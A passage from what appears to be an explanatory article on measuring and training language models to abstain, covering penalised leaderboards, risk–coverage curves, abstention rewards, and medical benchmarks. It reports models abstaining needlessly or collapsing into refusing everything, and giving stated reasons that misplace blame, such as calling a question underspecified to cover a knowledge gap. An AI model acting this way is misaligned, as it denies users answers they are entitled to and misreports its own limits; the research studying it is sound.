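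Ravikumar therefore wants testers to report the proper score, calculated only on the answers a model commits to, alongside the threshold scores and the abstention rate. The proper score has to be interpreted together with coverage, because a model that answers only the easiest questions will usually look better calibrated than one that tries them all, and a model that answers nothing has no proper score. Calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the confidence levels, a problem the Brier score avoids.

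On logic items, the stated confidence should refer to the verdict. A model that answers "unknown" with 95% confidence is 95% sure that the premises leave the conclusion open. If the correct answer is "true", the model receives a penalty of about 0.90, the same as if it had answered "false" with the same confidence.

### Current scores on an index that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the best-known leaderboard of this kind, fixes the penalty at 1. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six areas, including health, law and software engineering. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The highest score was 13.

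By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and gave no full answer to the other 9%. Easier questions do not explain the rise, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that most models could already answer, which lowered most scores.

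The same two figures show how Fable would score under other penalties if its answers stayed the same. It would score about 43 with a penalty of 3, break even at a penalty of about 6.6, and score about −29 with a penalty of 9, which is worse than never answering. So Fable, the best current model, is worth consulting on these questions if an error does less than six or seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Fable might decline more questions if the instructions stated a higher penalty, but this calculation doesn't account for that.

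Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, defined as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which ranks the models differently. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, while Fable's figures imply a rate of more than half. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Gemini would overtake Fable if it got at least a fifth of the questions right.

### Objections to penalties

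The hallucination rate is flawed because a model that never answers scores a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current Artificial Analysis board. On an earlier version of the board, a model with about one billion parameters ranked first, at 1%. Models this small store few facts and probably achieved these low rates by declining most questions.

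Penalised scores are less vulnerable to a model that always abstains. Such a model scores 0, so any model whose accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds p* beats it. It can rank first only when no other model exceeds p*, and then a user who really faces that penalty is better off using none of the others. The ranking is still useless for comparing what models can do. A leaderboard can deal with this by showing coverage and including a row for a program that always abstains. A logic test also needs a row for a program that always answers "unknown".

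Critics can also object that any particular penalty is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues reply that a stated penalty makes the grading objective even if the number is arbitrary, because every model knows the rule. Reporting a range of thresholds goes further, since readers can find their own. Often they need only know where two models change places. If one model has both more correct answers and more errors than another, their scores are equal when

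λ = (difference in correct answers) / (difference in wrong answers)

For o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the break-even penalty is 13.8 / 12.0 = 1.15, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 53%. Anyone who needs more confidence than that before acting should prefer Claude, though both models' scores are already negative at that threshold. A model with more correct answers and fewer errors than another scores higher at every penalty, so comparing the two doesn't require choosing one.

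Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. On a mislabelled question, a model that repeats the mistake gets a point, a model that abstains gets nothing even if its caution is justified, and a model that gives the true answer loses λ points. The curators who revised FOLIO, the logic dataset described earlier, corrected 8.4% of its labels. If those corrections are right, a model that answered every item correctly would score 91.6 − 8.4λ points per 100 items against the old labels, which is 83 with a penalty of 1 and 16 with a penalty of 9. Above a penalty of about 11, it would score higher by abstaining on every item. A tester should therefore settle the labels before raising the penalty, and should not set a threshold higher than the share of labels that are likely to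 be correct.

Finally, a model may abstain more often for some groups of users than for others. Ravikumar gives the example of medical questions in Swahili. If a model knows less in that language, it should decline more often, and an overall score will reward this without showing which users went without an answer. But if it declines more often even on questions it could have answered as well as in other languages, it is treating Swahili speakers worse. Ravikumar recommends publishing each group's abstention rate and the accuracy of the answers it received, on questions of matched difficulty.

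Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 English questions and gets 81 (90%) right. It answers 60 of 100 matched Swahili questions and gets 57 (95%) right. The higher accuracy in Swahili suggests that the model has a higher confidence threshold for answering in that language and is withholding some correct answers. This is only a hint, because accuracy on the answered questions doesn't show how the model would have done on those it declined. Prompting it for its best guess on the declined questions would test this directly. If 30 of the 40 Swahili guesses and 2 of the 10 English guesses were correct, the threshold would clearly be higher in Swahili.

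### Risk–coverage curves

Rescoring fixed answers at several penalties shows what those answers are worth to different users, but not what the model could achieve by answering more or fewer questions. To measure that, a tester needs the model's confidence on every item, including those it would decline. The tester ranks the items by confidence, keeps the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and plots the share of kept answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of items kept (the coverage).

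The two calibrated models compared earlier have different curves, although each got 70 of 100 items right. Model F had 90% confidence in 60 answers and 40% in the rest, while model G had 70% confidence in all 100.

| | Risk at 60% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | Best score, λ = 1 | Best score, λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model F | 10% | 22.5% | 30% | 48 | 36 |
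| Model G | 30% | 30% | 30% | 40 | 0 |

Model F's curve rises, while model G's is flat. With a penalty of 3, F scores best by answering only its 60 confident items, and G scores best by answering none.

The curve measures how well a model ranks its answers but not whether it abstains at the right point. If F ignored the penalty of 3 and answered everything, it would score 70 − 90 = −20, but its curve would be the same. A score at a fixed penalty reflects that mistake. Such a score can also rank models that answer different numbers of questions, whereas risk is comparable only at equal coverage. Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, which gives weight to levels of coverage that a particular user may never want.

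Moon tested how well models choose which questions to decline by comparing them with separate confidence signals at equal coverage, meaning that each signal declined as many questions as the model did. The models gave up about seven more correct answers per 100 abstentions than a signal based on asking the model afterwards whether its answer was correct. They gave up about six fewer than a signal based on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer, though that difference could be chance. These comparisons also changed with the grading method, so they don't establish whether the models chose well or badly.

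For invalid inferences, only "pass" should reduce coverage. If a tester counts "unknown" as declining, a flawless reasoner appears to cover just half of the 100-item set, and the risk excludes every false "unknown". Determinate and undetermined items also need separate curves, because a model that tends to answer "unknown" will have low risk on undetermined items and high risk on determinate ones, and a combined curve would rise or fall with the proportion of each in the test.

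## Training models to abstain, and what the training teaches

A scoring rule can also serve as a training signal. A developer who rewards abstentions more than errors hopes the model will learn to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. But the same training can instead produce a habit of abstaining that depends little on the item.

### One label for two kinds of question

Ling and colleagues point out that "I don't know" gives a model the same training signal whether the question has no determinate answer or was too hard. Suppose a developer uses that answer for both the wet-ground argument and a valid twelve-step argument that the model got wrong in an earlier test. The model could still learn two separate rules, because the questions differ, but a single rule such as "abstain on anything that looks complicated" might fit the examples equally well.

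*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that even leading models struggle to tell these two kinds of question apart. Users need to know which kind they have, because answering the first requires another fact, while answering the second requires a better reasoner.

Labels can also be unrelated to the questions, which is the purest case of a trained default. If a developer changes the answers to a random 30% of the questions to "I don't know", the model fits the data best by giving that reply 30% of the time, whatever the question.

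### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, a false premise or an outdated answer. Others were subjective, unclear or missing necessary context. The researchers made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

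Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% across two pairs of models, which compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. A drop in recall alone could mean that a model has become worse at recognising unanswerable questions or just more willing to answer everything. A combined measure that also counts needless abstentions showed the same trend.

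The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model with a saved version from each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but reduced it for questions with missing context, the kind closest to affirming the consequent. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced abstention overall. The researchers suspect that rewarding only correct answers makes models too ready to give definite answers.

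Later work mostly confirms the finding. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six pairs of models. The reasoning versions did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned versions did better on the unanswerable ones, a result that came mainly from four of the six pairs. This contrast is less direct evidence than a fall in abstention, because it would also grow if reasoning training improved answers to the answerable questions and left abstention unchanged.

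The same study suggests the loss is avoidable. Reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer the answerable questions. But the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned how those benchmarks remove information.

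### Rewards of +1, 0 and −λ

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, so an abstention earns no more than a wrong guess. Mohamadi and colleagues changed this in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation:

1. The model receives a problem, with permission to answer "I don't know".
2. It writes eight replies.
3. A program gives each correct answer 1 point, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −λ. Badly formatted replies incur a separate penalty.
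4. Training makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

Suppose that, on a hard problem, two replies are correct, five are wrong and one is an abstention. On an easy problem, six are correct, one is wrong and one is an abstention.

| | Average score | Abstention's score minus the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard problem, λ = 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
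| Hard problem, λ = 1 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| Easy problem, λ = 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Easy problem, λ = 1 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

Training discourages abstention on both problems when there is no penalty, and encourages it only on the hard one when the penalty is 1. In general, abstention becomes more likely when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below the answer threshold, λ/(1+λ), because the average score is then below zero. Models can therefore learn calibrated abstention from the reward without anyone labelling the hard problems.

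The method has two weak points. If none of the eight replies is an abstention, there is no abstention to reinforce. If all eight are abstentions, they all score the same, so the scores provide no basis for changing the model.

The main experiment used puzzles about five to seven islanders, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty λ, using 80,000 puzzles. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained, and 84% of its answers were correct. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones, and 95% of its answers were correct. With λ = 10, more than 99% of its answers were correct. Early in training, this last version abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, but it later went back to answering most of them.

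With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything. This was a failure of training, because the version trained with λ = 10 would have earned about 0.56 points per puzzle under the same penalty, while total abstention earns nothing. Abstaining on nearly everything can be reasonable in other cases. On medical exam questions, a version trained with λ = 10 declined 99.6%. At that penalty, answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 91%, and no version trained with a lower penalty was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered.

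### Checking which problems the model declines

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained versions of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems. They checked how often the version with no penalty solved the problems that each of the other versions usually declined, to see whether those versions declined the right ones.

| Error penalty (λ) | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of the λ = 0 version on the declined problems |
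| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75% |

If the models had abstained at random, the last column would be about 88.5% throughout. The much lower figures are good evidence that the models tended to abstain on harder problems. Every problem has a determinate answer, so these are all false abstentions, but when wrong answers are penalized, a model can still be right to decline a problem it can't solve.

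Some of the abstentions were needless, which the averages don't show. The λ = 0 version solved one of the islander puzzles on every attempt, while the λ = 10 version abstained on 72% of its attempts. In one of those abstentions, it followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 version and stopped just before the solution.

The researchers also trained a single model on maths problems, with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt. This model made little use of the stated penalty. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained versions. It learned a nearly fixed level of caution and behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6.

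### How training collapses into total abstention

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model that abstains too much may not recover. The reward is 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of success is above c. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model abstains 99.9% of the time and succeeds the other 0.1%. In a simplified setup with one adjustable score per outcome, the gradient on the score for success is the probability of success times its advantage over the average reward, or about 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006. This gradient approaches zero as abstention approaches 100%, so training does little to make success more likely.

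In a maze task, a small network could always reach the goal, but a safe square was easier to reach. With one standard training method, the network chose the safe square every time when the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more, and almost never when it was 0.1.

Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its original version. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that the usual form of this penalty doesn't solve the problem, because its corrective effect weakens at the same point as the reward's.

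Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so in the example above the push towards success stays at about 0.6. In practice, the model must still succeed occasionally, so that training has successes to reinforce. On problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, training with c = 0.8 reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

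The new objective also changes the optimal behaviour. Suppose a model has probability q of solving a problem it tries. If q is at least c, always trying maximises the objective. If q is lower, the best policy is to try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, that is 22% of the time, whereas never trying maximises the original reward. The method prevents collapse partly because the model still guesses some of the time.

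### The reasons models give

Mohamadi and colleagues inspected 44 abstentions on the islander puzzles. In 59%, the stated reason was time or effort, for example "This is taking too long". In 23%, it was that the puzzle was too hard, and in 5%, it was the number of cases to check. In the other 14%, the reasoning had reached an impasse, such as a contradiction.

The prompt had suggested much of this language, with instructions to answer "I don't know" if a puzzle seemed too complex or contradictory, or if the model couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. Replies did have a length limit, so some references to limited time may have been accurate. But the stated reasons are a poor guide to whether an abstention was justified, because they were similar whether it had avoided an error or declined a puzzle that other versions often solved. The models that Arora and colleagues trained gave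 similar reasons, including doubt about finishing "within the time allowed".

The researchers are too generous in considering the impasses the best-calibrated abstentions, because a contradiction rules out only the assumption that led to it. If assuming that an islander is truthful leads to a contradiction, the islander is a liar, and the model is closer to the solution.

### Training on medical exam questions

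In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, while the reward for abstaining varied. As that reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, abstention by IBM's Granite 2B went from 0% to 7%, 78% and 100%. Over the same range, the confidence needed for answering to earn more than abstaining rose from 25% to 65%. Granite was right on about 47% of questions, and a model with roughly that confidence in every answer should switch from answering to abstaining over this range, so the shift does not necessarily mean that training collapsed.

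In two further experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Granite on "I don't know" labels before reinforcement learning. One experiment applied the labels to a random 30% of questions, and the other to questions the model had missed. The table compares the results with the share of correct answers that would remain if the original model abstained at random. It also includes Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which was not trained on these labels.

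| | Abstained | Correct | Correct if abstaining at random | Accuracy when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite, random labels | 21% | 39% | 37% | 49% |
| Granite, labels on missed questions | 8% | 47% | 43% | 51% |
| Qwen, rewards only | 41% | 48% | 40% | 82% |

After training on random labels, Granite abstained almost at random, as one would expect if training had taught it a default. Assigning the labels to questions it had missed didn't clearly work better, but the test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. Qwen's accuracy rose from 67.5% on all questions to 82% on those it answered. This suggests that it had learned to decline the harder ones, though it may also have become better at answering.

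Before training, Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems. Training with rewards alone left its abstention rate at 0%, probably because it abstained too rarely for the rewards to reinforce the behaviour.

Some of the trained models' stated reasons for abstaining don't fit the question. One question is about what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, and the options compare the colours of its outer circle and inner square. Granite's stated reason for abstaining was that the question "lacks sufficient context about the visual semantics of the monitoring device". The question is awkwardly worded, but it tests whether the reader knows how the device works, and the answer key lists a correct option. The stated reason treats a gap in the model's knowledge as a flaw in the question, but Jha and colleagues present this as a correct abstention on an underspecified question. The reason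 does fit in another example, where Granite produced a flawed proof and then abstained on the grounds that the reasoning might not hold up. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common either kind of reason is.

### Withholding answers afterwards

A developer can also let the model answer everything and have a separate program withhold low-confidence answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with three ways of training models to abstain. R-Tuning uses labels based on which questions a model missed, TruthRL uses rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and UCPO adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

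The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They set the confidence threshold to give equal coverage in each comparison. The table shows the average share of answers that were wrong when confidence came from a probe of the model's activations. For the last column, they first trained the model for accuracy, with no reward for abstaining.

| Compared with | Trained to abstain | Withholding only | Accuracy training, then withholding |
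| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Withholding alone beat two of the methods but lost to TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues separated two ways of reducing errors: withholding wrong answers and correcting them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and must decline 30. If 25 of the declined answers were wrong, 15 errors remain among 70 answers, or 21%. If training also corrects five of those errors, 10 remain, or 14%.

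TruthRL did better because it had also learned to answer more questions correctly. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, and the best withholding method matched that rate. When the researchers also trained the withholding model for accuracy, the difference nearly disappeared. Across three versions of TruthRL, accuracy training followed by withholding had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That advantage came from the reasoning model, and the combination did slightly worse than TruthRL with the other two models.

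Withholding low-confidence answers works less well when the measure of confidence is weaker. Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a model to abstain, with a model trained to state its confidence, whose answers were withheld when that confidence fell below a threshold. At λ = 10, the model trained to abstain answered 66% of the maths problems and got 96% of those right, while the other answered 45% and got 94% of those right.

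A developer can change a confidence threshold at any time, but changing a trained policy requires retraining and may not work. Raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%, but coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. This may be because the training algorithm divides each reply's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. In a group with only errors and abstentions, this cancels out the size of the abstention reward. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant without the division, and their models' coverage changed with the penalty.

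All of Zhang and colleagues' questions had answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that confidence doesn't show whether a question has an answer, so a confidence threshold alone would probably miss many unanswerable ones. For logic items, however, withholding lets the developer train the model to answer "unknown" only when the premises leave the conclusion open. The separate program can then turn doubtful verdicts into "pass", so that doubt and an open conclusion never share a training label.

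### Checking a trained model for a default

None of these studies tested the trained models on matched valid and invalid arguments. A trainer can run this test using pairs like the lamp-and-door items, with topics and phrasings kept out of the training data. The model should answer them before and after training, with "unknown" and "pass" as separate options. If "unknown" answers increase equally on valid and invalid items, the training has probably taught the model to answer "unknown" by default. If they increase only on invalid items, the model has become better at recognising invalid arguments.

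The trainer should then test the model with different wording for abstention. If the training replies said "I don't know", the test could offer "pass" or "skip" instead and explain what it means. If the model stops abstaining, its abstention was tied to the original phrase. The matched pairs are still needed alongside this test, because a model that keeps abstaining may be doing so by default.

False abstentions on valid items should be compared with random abstention. Suppose the model got 80 of 100 valid items right before training and abstains on 20 afterwards. Random abstention would replace about 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. If the 20 abstentions instead replace 4 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, the model is mostly declining items it couldn't solve.

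A trainer can also limit false abstention directly. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that stops a model when phrases such as "impossible to determine" become too frequent in its reasoning. The trainer needs only answerable questions to set the threshold. With 99 of them, the trainer records the highest density of such phrases for each and uses the 95th-lowest value. The rule will then wrongly stop at most 5% of new answerable questions, provided they resemble the first 99. On a logic test, a stopped item should count as "pass", because the rule detects expressions of doubt and doesn't check whether the premises leave the conclusion undetermined.

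A trainer can require a model that answers "unknown" to describe two cases in which all the premises are true, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. For the argument "If it rains, the ground gets wet; the ground is wet; therefore it rained", these could be a rainy day and a dry day with a sprinkler running. A program can check both cases against the premises and reward "unknown" only if they hold. A model that answers "unknown" because a problem is long or difficult would then receive no reward.

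## Scoring abstention in medical tasks

Reasoning from a symptom to a disease has the form of affirming the consequent, so "unknown" is the correct answer on a logic test. That answer is also correct in a clinic, but it is of little use there because the doctor still has to decide what to do about the symptom.

### Useful ways of not giving a diagnosis

In the earlier flu example, a fever raised the probability of flu from 10% to about 36%. A model that doesn't want to commit to flu can respond in several ways:

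- **A ranked list with probabilities** shows the doctor what is most likely and which unlikely causes are too dangerous to ignore.
- **A request for a named test** shows how to settle the question. Suppose a flu test is positive for 90% of people with flu and 5% of people without it. A positive result raises the probability from 36% to 91%, and a negative one lowers it to 6%.
- **A referral** passes the decision to someone who can examine the patient.
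- **A bare abstention**, such as "I don't know", does none of these things.

A multiple-choice test with one "abstain" option treats the last three as the same answer and has no option for the first. Yet models seem to be weakest at these intermediate responses. Rao and colleagues gave 21 models 29 clinical cases and revealed the facts in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. With all the facts, every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time, but all of them did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier, as Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports.

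### How MedAbstain works

In January 2026, *Knowing When to Abstain* introduced MedAbstain, a test of whether models decline to answer medical questions that lack a key fact. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. For the last two, GPT-4.1-mini picked the fact a reader would most need to reach the known answer and rewrote the question without it.

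The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a list of answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, in this case 90%. Suppose a tester takes 99 questions with known answers, records the probability the model gave to the correct answer on each, and finds that the 90th-highest is 15%. On a new question, the list includes every option the model gives at least 15%. If the model gives four options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the list contains the first two. If it gives one option 95%, the list contains only that option. A longer list indicates greater uncertainty. As long as the new questions resemble the first 99, at least 90% of the lists will contain the correct answer on average.

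The researchers concluded that adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing a key fact did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The table shows results for five models that answered MedQA questions directly, without examples.

| | List length, original | List length, option added | List length, fact removed | Abstained, all facts given | Abstained, fact removed |
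| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 38.2% | 48.9% |

### Caution or a response to the option

Adding an option to abstain increases abstention partly by definition, since a model can't choose an option that isn't there. The last two columns are more informative because both include the option. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 49% of questions with a missing fact, but also on 38% of complete ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.3. Most of its abstentions were a response to the option rather than to the missing fact.

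Adding the abstention option can also lengthen the lists without changing the model's uncertainty. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step on MedQA, its lists contained all five original options, and all six after the researchers added abstention. The main finding also fits the less accurate models better, because for the four models that were most accurate on MedQA when answering directly (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o), removing a fact lengthened the lists more than adding the option did.

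GPT-4.1's lists grew by more than a third when a fact was deleted, but neither it nor the other three GPT models ever abstained. This may be partly because models were told in the prompt that one option was correct and asked to make their "best effort" to select it. The answer key also kept the original diagnosis after the deletion, so abstaining always lowered a model's accuracy.

The evidence that prompting doesn't help is weak. With four worked examples, Qwen3-8B abstained on 6% of complete questions and 29% of incomplete ones, compared with 8% and 13% without examples. The model may have become much better at telling them apart, or it may have matched the abstention rate in its examples, since abstaining was the correct answer in about a quarter of the examples available for incomplete questions and in none of those for complete ones. Some of the step-by-step results are also unreliable.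 GPT-4o's accuracy and list lengths on MedQA are identical with and without the missing fact, which suggests a copying error.

The researchers also asked people to judge, for 49 of the incomplete questions, whether an expert would abstain. The annotators said yes for 38. The model abstained on five of those and on two of the other 11. Five of its seven abstentions (71%) were therefore appropriate, which the researchers take to mean that it rarely abstained unnecessarily. But if the model had abstained at random, about 78% of its abstentions would have been appropriate (38 of 49). Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the model was good at choosing when to abstain, but it failed to abstain on 33 of the 38 questions where it should have.

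### Physicians and models on harder questions

Physicians use the option to abstain differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models graded the same answers by five smaller models to 3,800 German exam-style questions. The graders could mark each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

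| Average difficulty, as rated by the physicians | Physicians (median) | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fairly easy | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fairly hard | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Hardest | 13.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed most closely with the physicians' majority grades. Gemini matched the majority on 87.8% of answers, about as often as a typical physician matched the other nine. But it gave a definite grade to all 19,000 answers, so the roughly one in eight where it disagreed with the physicians were not flagged for review. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained most and agreed with the physicians least, so a higher abstention rate doesn't indicate a better grader.

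This is not a fair test of whether physicians know their limits better than models do. The graders had a reference answer and were judging answers, not making diagnoses. A neurologist may also find it more natural to say "I lack the expertise" about a question on skin disease than a model would when its prompt describes it as a medical expert. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The physicians' own ratings also defined which questions were hard. A physician who felt unable to judge an answer probably also rated the question as hard, which would produce some of the trend by itself.

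Philipp and colleagues recommend using risk–coverage curves to test whether the answers a model declines to grade are the ones it would have graded incorrectly. They don't conclude that models should simply abstain more.

### Questions with no correct option

Another way to test for overconfidence is to remove the correct diagnosis from the options and offer "none of the above". A model that chooses this answer is judging the other options to be wrong, which is different from abstaining.

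Making such questions takes medical judgment. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct answer to 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that a clinician confirmed this was the only correct answer for 68 of them. In the other 32, the new answer key might have penalised a defensible diagnosis. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that, on the 68, the change made the six models much less accurate, with DeepSeek among the best and Llama the worst.

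The altered questions also need to be mixed with intact ones. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) replaced the correct option in every question, so a program that always chose "none of the above" would have scored 100%. The researchers tested only the models on this version because people would easily spot the pattern.

MetaMedQA, which Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, used to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, has questions with a missing answer, questions that nobody could answer, and ordinary ones. In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) used its 1,373 items to compare two models:

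| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all items | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Recognised that the answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5, the stronger model, did much better on every measure, so the finding that scale doesn't help abstention may not hold for models beyond those tested in MedAbstain. But it still failed to recognise more than two in five of the unanswerable questions, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

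### Why Dutch medical schools dropped "don't know"

Medical schools faced the same scoring problem with students. The Dutch progress test asks students in all six years the same broad range of questions, so beginners can't be expected to know most of the answers. For years it included a "question mark" option, worth zero points, and deducted points for errors. *The progress test of medicine* explains that the test's organisers wanted students to learn that they couldn't know everything.

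The penalty was 1/(k − 1) points on a question with k options, according to *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*. Putting that into the formula for the answer threshold gives

p* = λ / (1 + λ) = 1/k

With four options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point and the threshold for answering is 25%, the chance of guessing right at random, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a point on average by guessing. Students who know something about a question therefore lose points on average if they leave it blank.

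Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, measured this effect in 337 radiology residents. Each resident answered 100 true-or-false items with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty, and 100 similar items with neither. Among men with the same knowledge and training, those who chose "don't know" on 10 more items per 100 scored about 3.9 points lower. Among women, the difference was about 2.5 points. The tendency to choose "don't know" explained 8% of the variation in scores, on top of what knowledge and training explained. But the option made scores more reliable (0.74 compared with 0.62 on a scale up to 1) because it reduced the noise from guessing.

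In 2022, Dutch schools switched to a computer-adaptive test, which picks harder or easier questions based on a student's earlier answers and has no question mark option for leaving a question blank. They wanted a more reliable measure of ability that didn't depend on test-taking strategy. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both versions. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one. The effect was largest in the first year and about half as large by the fifth.

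For example, two students take a test with 200 four-option questions, which deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer. One gets 100 right and leaves 100 blank. The other gets 110 right and 30 wrong, and leaves 60 blank. Both score 100. If they guessed blindly on the questions they left blank, both would average 125 correct answers. So if the more cautious students do better than the others when they have to answer every question, they probably knew something about the questions they had skipped.

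The reason for dropping the "don't know" option from exams applies less to models. An exam is supposed to measure knowledge, so a student's attitude to risk distorts the result. But a hospital choosing a model needs to know how readily it answers when unsure, because that affects patients. Testers should measure knowledge and willingness to guess separately, by asking for the model's best guess after it abstains. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest a similar solution for students called certainty-based marking, in which they state their confidence in each answer and the points depend on it.

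### Separate costs for errors, referrals and delay

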